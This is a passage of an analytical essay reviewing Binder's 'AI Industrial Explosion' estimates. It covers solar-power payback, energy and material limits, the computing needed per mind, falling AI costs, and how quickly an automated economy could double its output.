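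Binder thinks a payback time of roughly ten days is fairly robust, because the energy is spread over many materials and no single error would change the total much. This is reasonable for the materials. It is much less certain that such thin plastic would last a year in wind, hail and dust, but a shorter life would matter little. If every panel failed after three months, an economy doubling every 16 days would lose only about 2% of its panels, because the rest would be less than three months old.

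### From ten days to sixteen

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double in about a week, not counting the energy needed to build the smelters, wire mills and film plants.

Binder's breakeven time is how long a machine has to run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. An aluminum smelting cell takes about 2.6 million MJ to build and uses about 62 million MJ a year to make 810 tons of aluminum, so it breaks even after 16 days. Over a normal lifetime of decades, building the cell would add very little to the energy needed per ton of aluminum. But in an economy growing at rate λ, the average machine is only 1/λ old. At 5% a day that is 20 days, so building the cells adds 16 ÷ 20 = 80% to the energy needed per ton.

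Binder adds up the same effect for 36 processes. With λ measured per day, the result is

λ × (10.4 + 154λ) = 1

where the first term in the brackets is the energy for the solar system itself and the second is the energy for the factories. Faster growth makes the second term larger, because the factories are younger. The solution is λ = 0.054 per day.

The last correction is for lags. Materials take two or three days to process and install, new panels produce nothing until sunrise, and the factories take time to build.

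| What the calculation includes | Minimum doubling time |
|---|---|
| The solar system only | 7 days |
| Factories as well | 13 days |
| Factories and lags | 16 days |

The construction lags are the least believable part. Binder had Claude estimate how long each factory would take to build, and most estimates were two to three weeks, with up to five for the hottest furnaces. Real factories take many months even when builders hurry. If each factory took six months, the same method would give a minimum doubling time of about 33 days, and if each took a year, about seven weeks. The doubling time rises less than proportionally because factories account for only part of the energy, and slower growth gives each one longer to make up for the energy used to build it.

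Binder also tried replacing these minimal factories with ones as capital-intensive as today's. The system then doubles in 32 days before any lags are included. Adding six-month construction times would lengthen this to roughly two months.

Energy supply need not rule out monthly doubling if the panels and batteries work, the factories are light and robots can build them in weeks. Each of these conditions is well beyond current practice. The 16-day limit applies only to the power system, and Binder allows that robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains, could take longer to reproduce.

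### How many doublings sunlight allows

The world uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (TW). The earth has about 149 million square kilometers of land, and at 40 watts per square meter, covering all of it with Binder's panels would yield about 6,000 TW. That is 333 times present use, and

log₂(6,000 ÷ 18) = 8.4

so energy supply could double between eight and nine times. An economy that doubled every year would run out of land in a little over eight years. One that doubled every month would run out in less than nine months.

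"All land" includes farms, cities, forests and Antarctica. Using only the third that is desert would reduce the total by about one and a half doublings, or about six weeks of growth at one doubling a month.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) are more optimistic. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they call a rough research note, they estimate that solar power on earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold, or between eleven and twelve doublings. Multiplying today's energy use of 18 TW by 3,000 gives 54,000 TW, more than half of all the sunlight that reaches the earth's surface. Even the best laboratory cells couldn't deliver that much if they covered the whole planet, so the estimate looks too high unless it starts from a smaller figure for today's use. The thousandfold limit that Erdil and Besiroglu use, about ten doublings,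 lies between the two estimates.

The disagreement makes little difference to monthly doubling. A ninefold difference in available energy is worth only about three more months.

Hanson expects the era of ems to last only a year or so, which fits these limits fairly well. Doubling today's energy use every month for a year would require about 74,000 TW, but on Binder's figures, an em economy that began with a tenth of the world's energy could double its energy use almost twelve times. The number of minds could also double more often than the power supply. Davidson and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used only 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise about 100-fold, which would allow six or seven more doublings of AI computing. Some of that increase has already happened.

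Scarce materials could stop the panels from spreading long before they covered the land. Dividing known reserves by the amounts in Binder's design gives these limits:

| Material | Power at which reserves run out | Doublings from 18 TW | Possible way around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 60 TW | 1.8 | Cells designed without it |
| Iodine | 70 TW | 1.9 | Extraction from seawater, at higher cost |
| Tin | 480 TW | 4.7 | None identified |
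| Nickel | 540 TW | 4.9 | Poorer ores |
| Copper | 1,100 TW | 5.9 | Aluminum, poorer ores |

Cesium and iodine would run short after fewer than two doublings, which at monthly doubling leaves less than two months to redesign the cells or start processing seawater on an enormous scale. Binder writes that copper would run short only once panels covered most of the land, which is true only if undiscovered deposits count. Reserves alone would run out with less than a fifth of the land covered. Reserves tend to grow when prices rise, but exploring for new deposits and opening mines takes time.

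Waste heat is another limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Human activity, mainly through greenhouse gases, already traps roughly 3 extra watts per square meter of the earth's surface, or about 1,500 TW in total. An economy running on nuclear power would release that much heat directly after six to seven doublings. Solar panels add less heat, since most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the ground anyway, but they can still make the surface darker. Suppose desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight and the panels reflect 10%. With 200 watts of sunlight per square meter, the panels would absorb an extra 50 watts to deliver 40 watts of electricity. Over dark forest they would add hardly any heat. An economy that covered the deserts with panels would therefore probably have to brighten other surfaces to keep the planet cool.

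Collecting sunlight in space would lift the limit almost entirely. Davidson and colleagues estimate that capturing all the Sun's output would provide about a billion times more energy than solar power on Earth, which is another 30 doublings. Beaming most of that energy down would overheat the planet, so the factories and computers that used it would have to be in space.

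## How much computing a mind needs and how fast it gets cheaper

The number of digital minds can also grow without any new chips or power plants if each mind needs less computing over time. Shiller estimates that recent world output of AI chips is equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia Blackwells. Together, these chips can do roughly 2 × 10^22 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) per second, or FLOP/s. That could run 20 million minds that need 10^15 FLOP/s each, 20,000 that need 10^18, or 20 that need 10^21. Nobody can yet rule out any of these three requirements for a human-level mind.

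How much work AI hardware can do already depends heavily on which model it runs. Li and Bye projected how much AI hardware manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027. Running nonstop, that hardware could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees with today's most capable models, or as many as 8 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less computing. Switching to DeepSeek on the same machines would thus multiply the hours of work by 11 to 57, equivalent to doubling the hardware three and a half to six times, though an hour of DeepSeek's work is probably worth less.

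### Matching what a brain does

Binder's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human-level mind comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which asks how much computing would be enough to do any mental task as well as a brain, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- Model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Carlsmith finds estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.
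- Take a part of the brain that AI can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up. Carlsmith gives this less weight, because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.
- Use the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit.
- Use the rate at which brain cells communicate, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly.

The energy method relies on Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. One joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 6 × 10^21 bits a second. If an arithmetic operation takes about ten erasures, as Davidson and colleagues assume for computer chips, the limit is about 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

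Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for a mind, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Neuroscientists don't agree on the amount, and Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have favored low numbers. On the other hand, all the methods estimate an amount that is enough, not necessarily the minimum, and software that works differently from a brain might need less.

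Besides doing arithmetic, a computer running a mind has to store it and move data to the processors fast enough to keep them busy. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses (the connections between neurons). Its creator didn't have that much memory, so the program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

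### Simulating a particular person

Carlsmith's estimate applies only to AI systems that match human performance on tasks, not to brain emulations. Such a system can do accounting as well as Alice by any method that works, but an emulation of Alice has to reproduce what goes on in her brain.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation ranks possible simulations by their level of detail, from simplified networks of neurons down to individual molecules. The computing required rises steeply with the detail, and nobody knows how much detail is needed to preserve a person's abilities. If the chemistry inside each neuron matters, an em could easily need thousands or millions of times Carlsmith's central figure. The energy limit doesn't cap this requirement, because a computer may have to calculate molecular motions that happen in the brain without any calculation.

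### What a replaced worker costs

Binder's $425,000 server replaces 130 workers, so it costs about $3,300 per worker replaced. A simplified model of the economy shows how growth changes if each mind needs more computing.

Suppose each worker earns $70,000 and wages are half the value of production, so each worker accounts for $140,000 of output a year. Each also uses $150,000 of factories, machines and power plants. All capital loses 10% of its value a year, and the economy reinvests everything. If minds were free, the growth rate λ would be 140 ÷ 150 − 0.10 = 0.83, close to Binder's 0.85 for free labor at emergency utilization. Adding the cost of computing gives:

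| Computing per mind (FLOP/s) | Data-center capital per worker | Time to earn it back from a $70,000 wage | Growth rate λ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | $3,300 | 17 days | 0.81 | 10 months |
| 10^16 | $33,000 | 6 months | 0.67 | 12 months |
| 10^17 | $330,000 | 4.7 years | 0.19 | 3.6 years |
| 10^18 | $3.3 million | 47 years | −0.06 | never |

If a mind needs 10^18 FLOP/s, replacing worn-out computers would cost $330,000 a year per worker, more than twice what the worker produces. Nobody would buy such minds to do ordinary work, so people would keep their jobs. Growth stops when the requirement reaches about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s per mind, which is above the range Carlsmith finds most plausible but well within what an emulation might need.

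The table leaves out robots and electricity. By Binder's figures, a server draws 12 kilowatts, or about 92 watts for each worker it replaces. If replacing a worker took a thousand times as much computing, it would require about 92 kilowatts, and replacing 100 million workers would require about 9 terawatts, half the world's current energy use.

Monthly doubling requires a much lower capital cost, at most about $17,000 per worker for all capital together (140,000 ÷ 8.4). If a mind needed more than about five times Carlsmith's central figure for computing power, its hardware alone would exceed this limit at today's prices.

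Once minds are cheap, making them cheaper adds little to growth. Cutting the computing cost from $3,300 to nothing raises λ only from 0.81 to 0.83, because nearly all the remaining capital is buildings and machinery. In Hanson's 1998 model, by contrast, computing can always replace factories, so falling computer prices keep adding to growth. This difference explains part of the gap between Hanson's estimates and Binder's, which could differ even if both assumed the same price for a mind.

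### When emulations become cheap enough

Hanson responds to high estimates of computing per mind by arguing that an em economy begins only once ems are cheap enough to compete with human workers. If an em needs 10^18 FLOP/s, the em economy starts later but does not necessarily grow more slowly.

This is a good answer to the claim that expensive ems would permanently rule out fast growth. It works less well for monthly doubling, because ems would start to compete long before they were cheap enough for that. Suppose 10% of the hardware wears out each year and investors want a 10% yearly return on top of that. An em then undercuts a $70,000 wage once its hardware costs less than $350,000. At that price, the simplified economy takes nearly four years to double.

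The hardware for each em would have to become another 21 times cheaper to get under the $17,000 limit for monthly doubling. If computer prices halve every two years, as in Hanson's 1998 example, this would take about nine years, far longer than the year or so Hanson expects the em era to last. If the cost of running a mind falls 13-fold a year, it would take about 14 months. Ems might speed up the research that makes hardware cheaper, but it would still take time to go from ems cheap enough to hire to ems cheap enough to double monthly.

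### How fast AI gets cheaper

The 13-fold figure comes from Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering math, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, so a fixed budget buys twice as much every 3.2 months. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) gives the same rate for the period since 2023, and coarser evidence suggests that this rate goes back to late 2021.

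The best-known example is more extreme than the average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold.

Better software, smaller models and competition between sellers must account for most of the improvement, because Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls six times faster than the price of computing. If this compares exponential rates, as their other comparisons suggest, the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.5 each year. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but this saving applies to making a mind rather than running it.

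Other measurements of how fast AI prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one math test and 3.2-fold on another.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest estimates of price decline, based on 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. In that paper's data, quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026 (a fall of 0.73 log points a year). The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, increased token use faster than token prices fell.

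| What gets cheaper | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (implied by Roodman and Bye) | 1.5-fold | 19 months |
| Computing to train a given capability (Epoch AI) | 6-fold | 5 months |
| A given benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| A given benchmark score (*The Price of Progress*) | 5- to 10-fold | 4–5 months |
| AI services, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
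| A completed task (Zhu) | none | – |

These results can both be right, because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches an old score, while Zhu tracks prices across the whole market. But an employer pays for finished work, so Zhu's flat price per task is a good reason not to treat the 13-fold figure as growth in the number of workers a data center can run. Zhu's index is also sensitive to which benchmarks it includes. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data shifts it by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the headline figure.

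Prices can also fall without any reduction in the computing used. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given performance level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the level is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A reader of their article added that investors may be covering losses on each sale.

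Li's figures give a more direct measure of minds per machine. They imply that each unit of raw computing supported about 1.8 times as many agents after a year, a doubling every 15 months. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Li's index compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s, so some of this gain came from better-balanced machines and wouldn't be available on old ones.

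### Why emulations may not follow

AI developers can cut the cost of reaching a benchmark score by changing almost anything about the model, as long as it still gets the answers right. They can train a smaller model, use fewer numbers per calculation, or drop knowledge the task doesn't need. Engineers working on an em have less freedom, because changing too much of the simulation would change the person or break the mind. They could write more efficient code and find out which biological details the em can do without, but if they already knew which details mattered, they would have little left to remove.

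Cheaper chips would lower the cost of both ems and AI systems. An em that needed 10^18 FLOP/s would have to become a thousand times cheaper to match the $3,300 worker. That would take about 16 years with chips alone improving 1.5-fold a year, and less than three years at 13-fold a year. AI developers' recent progress is therefore a poor guide to when ems will become affordable, though it supports the view that AI systems would fill most jobs first.

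### How far efficiency can go

Even for AI systems, the cost of a mind probably can't keep falling 13-fold a year for long. With the effect of cheaper chips divided out, the computing needed to reach a given score falls about 8.5-fold a year. If a human-level mind needed 10^15 FLOP/s and that requirement fell at the same rate, after five years it would be only about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, far less than a modern phone provides. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but it would be a remarkable discovery.

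Chips have more definite limits. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that current types of chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 3 million times the roughly 10^13 that current chips manage. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed that limit.

If energy efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, the same rate at which computing gets cheaper, the 200-fold gain would be used up in about 12 years. If the number of minds doubled every month through efficiency gains alone, it would be used up in less than eight months.

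Davidson and colleagues are more optimistic about software, estimating that it could improve by about 13 powers of ten. They compare the 10^24 operations that a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning with the 10^29 for training GPT-6, as they imagined it in early 2025, which suggests at least five powers of ten. Better data and better learning methods than the brain's might add another 4 to 12. If software improved 13-fold a year, even 13 powers of ten would run out in under 12 years.

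However, this is an estimate of how efficiently a system could learn. Training happens once, and any number of copies can share the result, but each copy needs its own computing to run. A mind that took very little computing to train might still need a lot to run.

### More minds in the same factories

If better software doubles the number of minds while the number of factories and power plants stays the same, steel output won't double, because the existing mills are already staffed. In the earlier example with computing and buildings, unlimited computing only doubled output at an elasticity of 0.5. But the additional minds can still do research, and a discovery that raises every mill's output by 10% doesn't require building another mill.

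Epoch AI describes the simplest feedback loop in AI software research, in which better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly discoveries become harder to make. If doubling all the research done so far makes algorithms 2.3 times as efficient, each doubling of the number of researchers takes about 11% less time than the one before. If it makes them only 1.7 times as efficient, each doubling of the number of researchers takes about 24% longer than the one before. Epoch AI questions this model, partly because there may be limits on how much research can run in parallel.

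*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole economy. Its model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if these two feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

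The two feedbacks can speed up progress together even if neither is strong enough to do so alone. Suppose that, after technology doubles, keeping up the same pace takes twice the research effort. If better software raises effective research effort by only 50%, and nothing else changes, progress slows. But if the richer economy also pays for 40% more research, total effort rises 2.1-fold (1.5 × 1.4) and progress speeds up.

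A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress reaches a "singularity", where growth becomes infinite, within six years if software research is fully automated along with 5% of the work in other sectors. Limited energy makes infinite growth impossible, so the six-year result is best read as a sign that modest automation outside software could have a large effect on growth.

Forethought gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress, about 65% for the loop in which AI designs better chips, and 80% for the loop in which robots build more chips. These estimates draw on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who also worked on the 2026 model, so the estimates and the model aren't independent.

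How much the research raises physical output depends on what people can improve without replacing equipment. Every factory can start using new scheduling software the same day, and a better recipe might raise a chip fab's yield within a few production runs, but a lighter power plant or a faster machine tool doesn't raise output until someone builds it.

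## How long the first doubling from today's economy would take

Binder's doubling time of 1.2 years applies to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, which no country has. In that mix, machinery's share of output is about 16 times its share in the United States today, and the share of basic metals is about 11 times as large. Most American businesses serve consumers, and a hospital or a cereal factory can't make machine tools. The few factories that can would first have to make many more of them. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the first doubling would take four to five years and the second about half as long.

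### A small sector that reinvests everything

Part 2 begins with a toy model. Investors set up a group of factories run entirely by robots. Each year the rest of the economy supplies them with a fixed share *f* of national output Y, in the form of machines and materials. The robot factories also reinvest everything they make, so on their own they would grow at the self-reproduction rate λ. Their capital K therefore increases each year by

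λK + fY

and if they start from nothing, after *t* years they have

K = (fY ÷ λ) × (e^(λt) − 1)

National output has doubled once the robot factories produce as much as the old economy does. If a dollar of yearly output takes κ dollars of capital, this happens when K = κY, which takes

T = ln(1 + λκ ÷ f) ÷ λ

years. With κ = 3, roughly the ratio for the whole US economy, the formula gives these times for the first doubling:

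| Share of output invested (f) | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |

At λ = 0.6, cutting investment 130-fold, from 13% of output to 0.1%, less than triples the wait. The robot factories soon produce far more capital than outside investment adds, so starting smaller only means they must double about seven more times to catch up. The growth rate matters much more because it sets how long each doubling takes.

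The 13% is what the United States now invests in physical capital, including housing. Binder treats it as a rough upper limit for the toy model, because most of the rest of the economy makes things a robot factory wouldn't use.

A ratio of 3 is too high for the robot factories, though. If they needed $3 of capital to make $1 of output a year, they could grow by at most a third a year, even if they reinvested everything. Growth of 60% a year requires a ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. At that ratio the formula simplifies to ln(1 + 1/f) ÷ λ. When investment is 13%, the first doubling then takes 3.6 years instead of 4.5, which is still about three times as long as a doubling at the full 60% rate.

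### The model with 71 industries

The full model replaces the robot factories with 71 industries rather than the 398 in Part 1, which would take too long to solve. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and what new capital it gets. No industry can produce more than its existing capital allows. The planner must keep consumption at today's level and can invest only the output left after consumption, the industries' own inputs and the replacement of worn-out capital. Foreign trade continues at its present level.

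The planner's choice of final product hardly matters. By the turnpike theorem, the quickest way to make a lot of anything over a long enough period is to move first to the fastest-growing mix of industries, then switch to the desired product near the end. A driver on a long trip does much the same by taking a highway that doesn't lead directly to the destination.

Machinery and basic metals double within months in this model. They are so small today that a modest transfer of resources is enough. Construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities, which are mainly electricity, take the longest of the industries that growth depends on:

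| Time for utilities to reach | Current plant hours | Emergency utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's output | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Both columns include the cost of robots and computing. Free labor would save only about two months on the first doubling at current hours.

Binder uses utilities to measure the size of the whole economy because every industry needs energy. Electricity generation is already a large industry, which leaves less room to expand it with resources from other industries, and power plants need a lot of capital. A measure based on machinery would make the first doubling look almost immediate.

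Total output at today's prices would double at about the same time as electricity. At emergency utilization, investment passes 60% of output by the second year, which leaves less than 40% for consumption. People now consume about four-fifths of output, so if they still consume the same amount, total output must have doubled.

Part of the difference between the two columns is a one-time gain from running existing plants harder. The planner can do this from the first day, but after that it has to build new plants. For utilities at emergency utilization, the doubling time is 1.1 years by the third doubling, close to its long-run value.

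### Why old buildings are little help

Converting the roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment already in the United States would make electricity double only a few months sooner, even if an unrealistically large part of it could be reused. Binder tests this by letting the planner demolish any industry's capital and reuse part of the construction work, machinery and electronics in it.

Most of the capital that growth doesn't need is housing, shops, offices and hospitals. People are using these buildings, and a house contains little that would help build a steelworks. Delaying purchases of durable goods such as cars and refrigerators also makes almost no difference, because these goods account for less than 2% of consumption.

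### Adding lags and ordinary saving

The 2.4 years assume that new capital works as soon as someone pays for it. A lag hurts twice during the transition, because it slows both the change in the mix of industries and the growth that follows. These are the times for electricity to double once at emergency utilization:

| Most that people save | No lag | Six-month average lag | One-year average lag |
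|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of output or more | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Saving more than about 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. With a six-month lag, the second doubling takes 1.9 years if people save 70%, 2.3 years if they save 50% and 3.2 years if they save 30%.

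The estimate of four to five years therefore requires people to save about half of what they produce. If they kept consuming four-fifths, the first doubling would take almost six years with no lag, and probably about seven with a six-month lag.

The lag could easily be longer at the start. Binder expects robot crews to bring the average down to 0.3–0.5 years, but those crews would have to exist first. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that new facilities in many regions now wait 4–10 years for a grid connection. Each extra year of average lag adds about three years to the first doubling, so an average lag of two years would lengthen it to around nine years. Slow construction could therefore delay a fast-growing economy by most of a decade, though it affects the eventual growth rate much less.

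### How much people would consume in the long run

Once the economy has the right mix, consumption still slows it down. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates by how much with the Ramsey model, economists' standard way of working out how much people should save. People have two reasons to spend now instead of later. They are impatient, at a rate ρ, and they expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will be worth less to them. The second reason is stronger when consumption grows faster, so it equals η × g, where g is the growth rate and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People save until the return on capital just makes up for both:

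λ = ρ + ηg, or g = (λ − ρ) ÷ η

Binder's results match ρ = 0.10 and η = 1.5. With λ = 0.59, growth falls to (0.59 − 0.10) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.32, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.2 years. People then reinvest about 54% of what is left after replacing worn-out capital.

Published estimates of η range from about 1 to 2. The economy would double every 1.4 years if η were 1 and every 2.8 years if it were 2. People who thought a catastrophe might soon wipe out their savings would have good reason to spend them. If this raised ρ, the measure of impatience, to 0.30, the doubling time would be 3.6 years.

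Binder also gives a simpler example in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. This figure seems to be twice the ten-month doubling time that leaves out construction lags and costlier mining. Including both would raise the 20 months to about 28, slightly longer than in the Ramsey example, where people reinvest a little more than half. Consumption would double as often as output, so people wouldn't be making a sacrifice for long.

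Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* notes that people who expect explosive growth have little desire to save unless interest rates are very high. An automated economy could pay such rates, since capital that reproduces itself at 59% a year earns far more than any ordinary investment. Financing growth is harder in the first few years, because investors would have to believe in those returns before many of the factories existed.

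### Who would buy the output?

Factories produce goods because people want to buy them, and nobody needs a new car every other day. Most people also live on wages, and if machines did all the work, most of the income now paid as wages would go to the machines' owners.

During the first doubling, factories would sell mainly to other factories. Steelworks would sell to machine builders, who would sell to power companies and more steelworks. The owners would receive the income that workers used to get, and there would be enough demand for the output as long as the owners spent that income on consumption or more capital.

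Competition gives countries and companies a strong reason to keep expanding. Suppose two countries start out equal and their capital can grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will produce 2.2 times as much as the second after two years. Companies that reinvested less than their rivals would fall behind in the same way.

Unmet need is also large. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. But the people with the greatest needs could buy that output only if they had an income from shares in the machines or from government payments. Otherwise, growth beyond the first few doublings would depend on what a fairly small number of owners and governments wanted to build. The demand objection therefore gives little reason to expect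 a slow first doubling, though it gives more reason to doubt that growth would continue at full speed for decades.

### Building the first robots

At emergency utilization, the full model passes 20 million robots around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. It assumes each robot costs $30,000. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates that today's humanoids cost about $100,000, with perhaps 10,000 made a year, and expects costs to fall about 20% each time production doubles. At that rate, the price would reach $30,000 after between five and six doublings, at roughly 420,000 robots a year. That is small compared with 20 million, so the assumed price looks reasonable. But Todd also cites reductions as low as 5% per doubling in other industries, and at that rate robots would stay expensive for a very long time.

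Binder checks the robot numbers against *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a supply-chain study by Epoch AI. The study estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. In its scenario, robots become useful enough for demand to soar at the end of 2027, when output might be 200,000 a year. By the end of 2030, output of 1.5–3 million a year looks clearly achievable, 5–10 million looks plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

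The scarcest component is the reducer, a precise gearbox that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, including six of the planetary type. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for only about 500,000 humanoids even if nobody else buys any. A shortage of a cheap part like this could hold up production without showing in Binder's dollar totals. However, reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think suppliers could increase output 10- to 30-fold under strong demand.

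Assembly plants should be less of a problem. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas factories, and building that space would take perhaps 40,000 construction workers. A new plant could open in six to nine months in China, but in most Western countries it would take two years or more.

If annual output of humanoids grew steadily from 200,000 to 5–10 million in three years and then doubled in the fourth, the world would by then have made roughly 12–22 million. This is close to Binder's figure of 20 million, which is for the United States alone. If production reached only the 1.5–3 million a year that looks clearly achievable, the total would be 4–7 million. The model's robot production in the first few years is therefore optimistic, unless other kinds of robot do much of the work.

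Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and mostly leave out robots that build more robots. Their estimates probably become too low once millions of capable robots are working.

### Which way the assumptions err

The model assumes a single planner, which makes the transition too fast. The planner knows exactly which industries to expand and never builds a steelworks a year before its power plant is ready. Real companies have to guess what their customers will need, and some will wait to see whether the boom lasts. Rising prices would help coordinate them, but Binder expects physical goods in general to become more expensive at first. People might object to that, even though the model keeps their consumption constant.

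Wartime economies come closest to having a planner. Denain and Rivière find that US tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling every five or six months, and that fighter production doubled about every eight months. This supports the model's claim that single industries can double in months. But the government was drawing resources from a much larger economy, and it still took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

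Assuming that machines can do every job on the first day also makes the projected transition too fast. Until they can, the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe would slow growth. Binder replies that slow adoption would delay the explosion by a few years without stopping it, and that this matters little when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is fair for the long-run growth rate, but the delay could be as long as the first doubling itself.

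The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks what share of each dollar spent on a product goes to capital rather than labor across the whole supply chain, which is one sign of how complete automation is. If that share approached 100% for machine tools, steel and electricity, the model's starting point would look much more realistic.

Starting from the 2017 economy makes the transition too slow, since companies would probably have built many more robots, power plants and automated factories before the last jobs were automated. The model with lags also starts with no construction under way, so nothing new opens until the first lag has passed. The time saved by starting earlier depends on what companies build. Data centers are a tiny part of the fastest-growing mix, so today's AI boom helps mainly through the power plants that come with it. Building more machine-tool factories would help much more,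 but there is no comparable boom in them.

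## What would bring the doubling time from a year down to a month

To double every month instead of every year, an economy would have to raise its growth rate λ 12-fold, from 0.69 to 8.3 a year. Lags make this harder, and those in Part 3 of Binder's series average a little under three months. With lags that long, monthly doubling would require capital about 66 times as productive as in Binder's economy that doubles yearly. If lags averaged two weeks, capital would still have to be about 15 times as productive.

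Existing production methods might double or triple the growth rate. The rest would have to come from machines that nobody has built.

### Faster growth with existing methods

In Part 3, Binder examines how fast an automated economy could grow using only methods that factories use now or have used since 1947. The starting point is λ = 0.68, which already allows for robots, computing and fast construction. Binder then considers five changes.

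**Companies would no longer provide for human staff.** A mining company today buys lunches, leases offices, runs a payroll system and drives trucks with cabs. Binder removes offices from the estimate, keeps warehouses, and cuts the cost of vehicles and factory buildings that include cabs, bathrooms or parking by 10%. This change alone raises λ to 0.88, a doubling every nine and a half months. Binder is more confident in it than in the next three.

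AI managers could raise output by running every plant more like the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI managers could close only about a third of this gap, because the rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. That works out to about 12% more output in manufacturing, and Binder assumes 10% elsewhere. Half of the gain comes from saving labor, which hardly matters once labor is cheap.

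**Cheaper machines with shorter lives.** Owning a machine has two costs, wear and the return that the same money could have earned elsewhere:

yearly cost = price × (return on capital + share worn out per year)

Suppose a company can put up either a $100 million building that loses 3% of its value a year or a $60 million building that does the same job but loses 17% a year.

| Return on capital | Yearly cost, durable building | Yearly cost, cheap building |
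|---|---|---|
| 5% (today) | $8 million | $13 million |
| 69% (yearly doubling) | $72 million | $52 million |
| 832% (monthly doubling) | $835 million | $509 million |

The cheap building becomes the better choice once capital earns more than 18% a year. As with the one-year solar panels, durability is mostly wasted when growth is fast. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billion-fold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years.

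Capital can shrink only so far, because a foundation still has to carry its load and a power line its current. Binder had Claude estimate how far each type of capital could shrink, and the estimates add nearly 0.17 to λ, about half of it from buildings. No measurements support the estimates, so this change is much less certain than removing offices.

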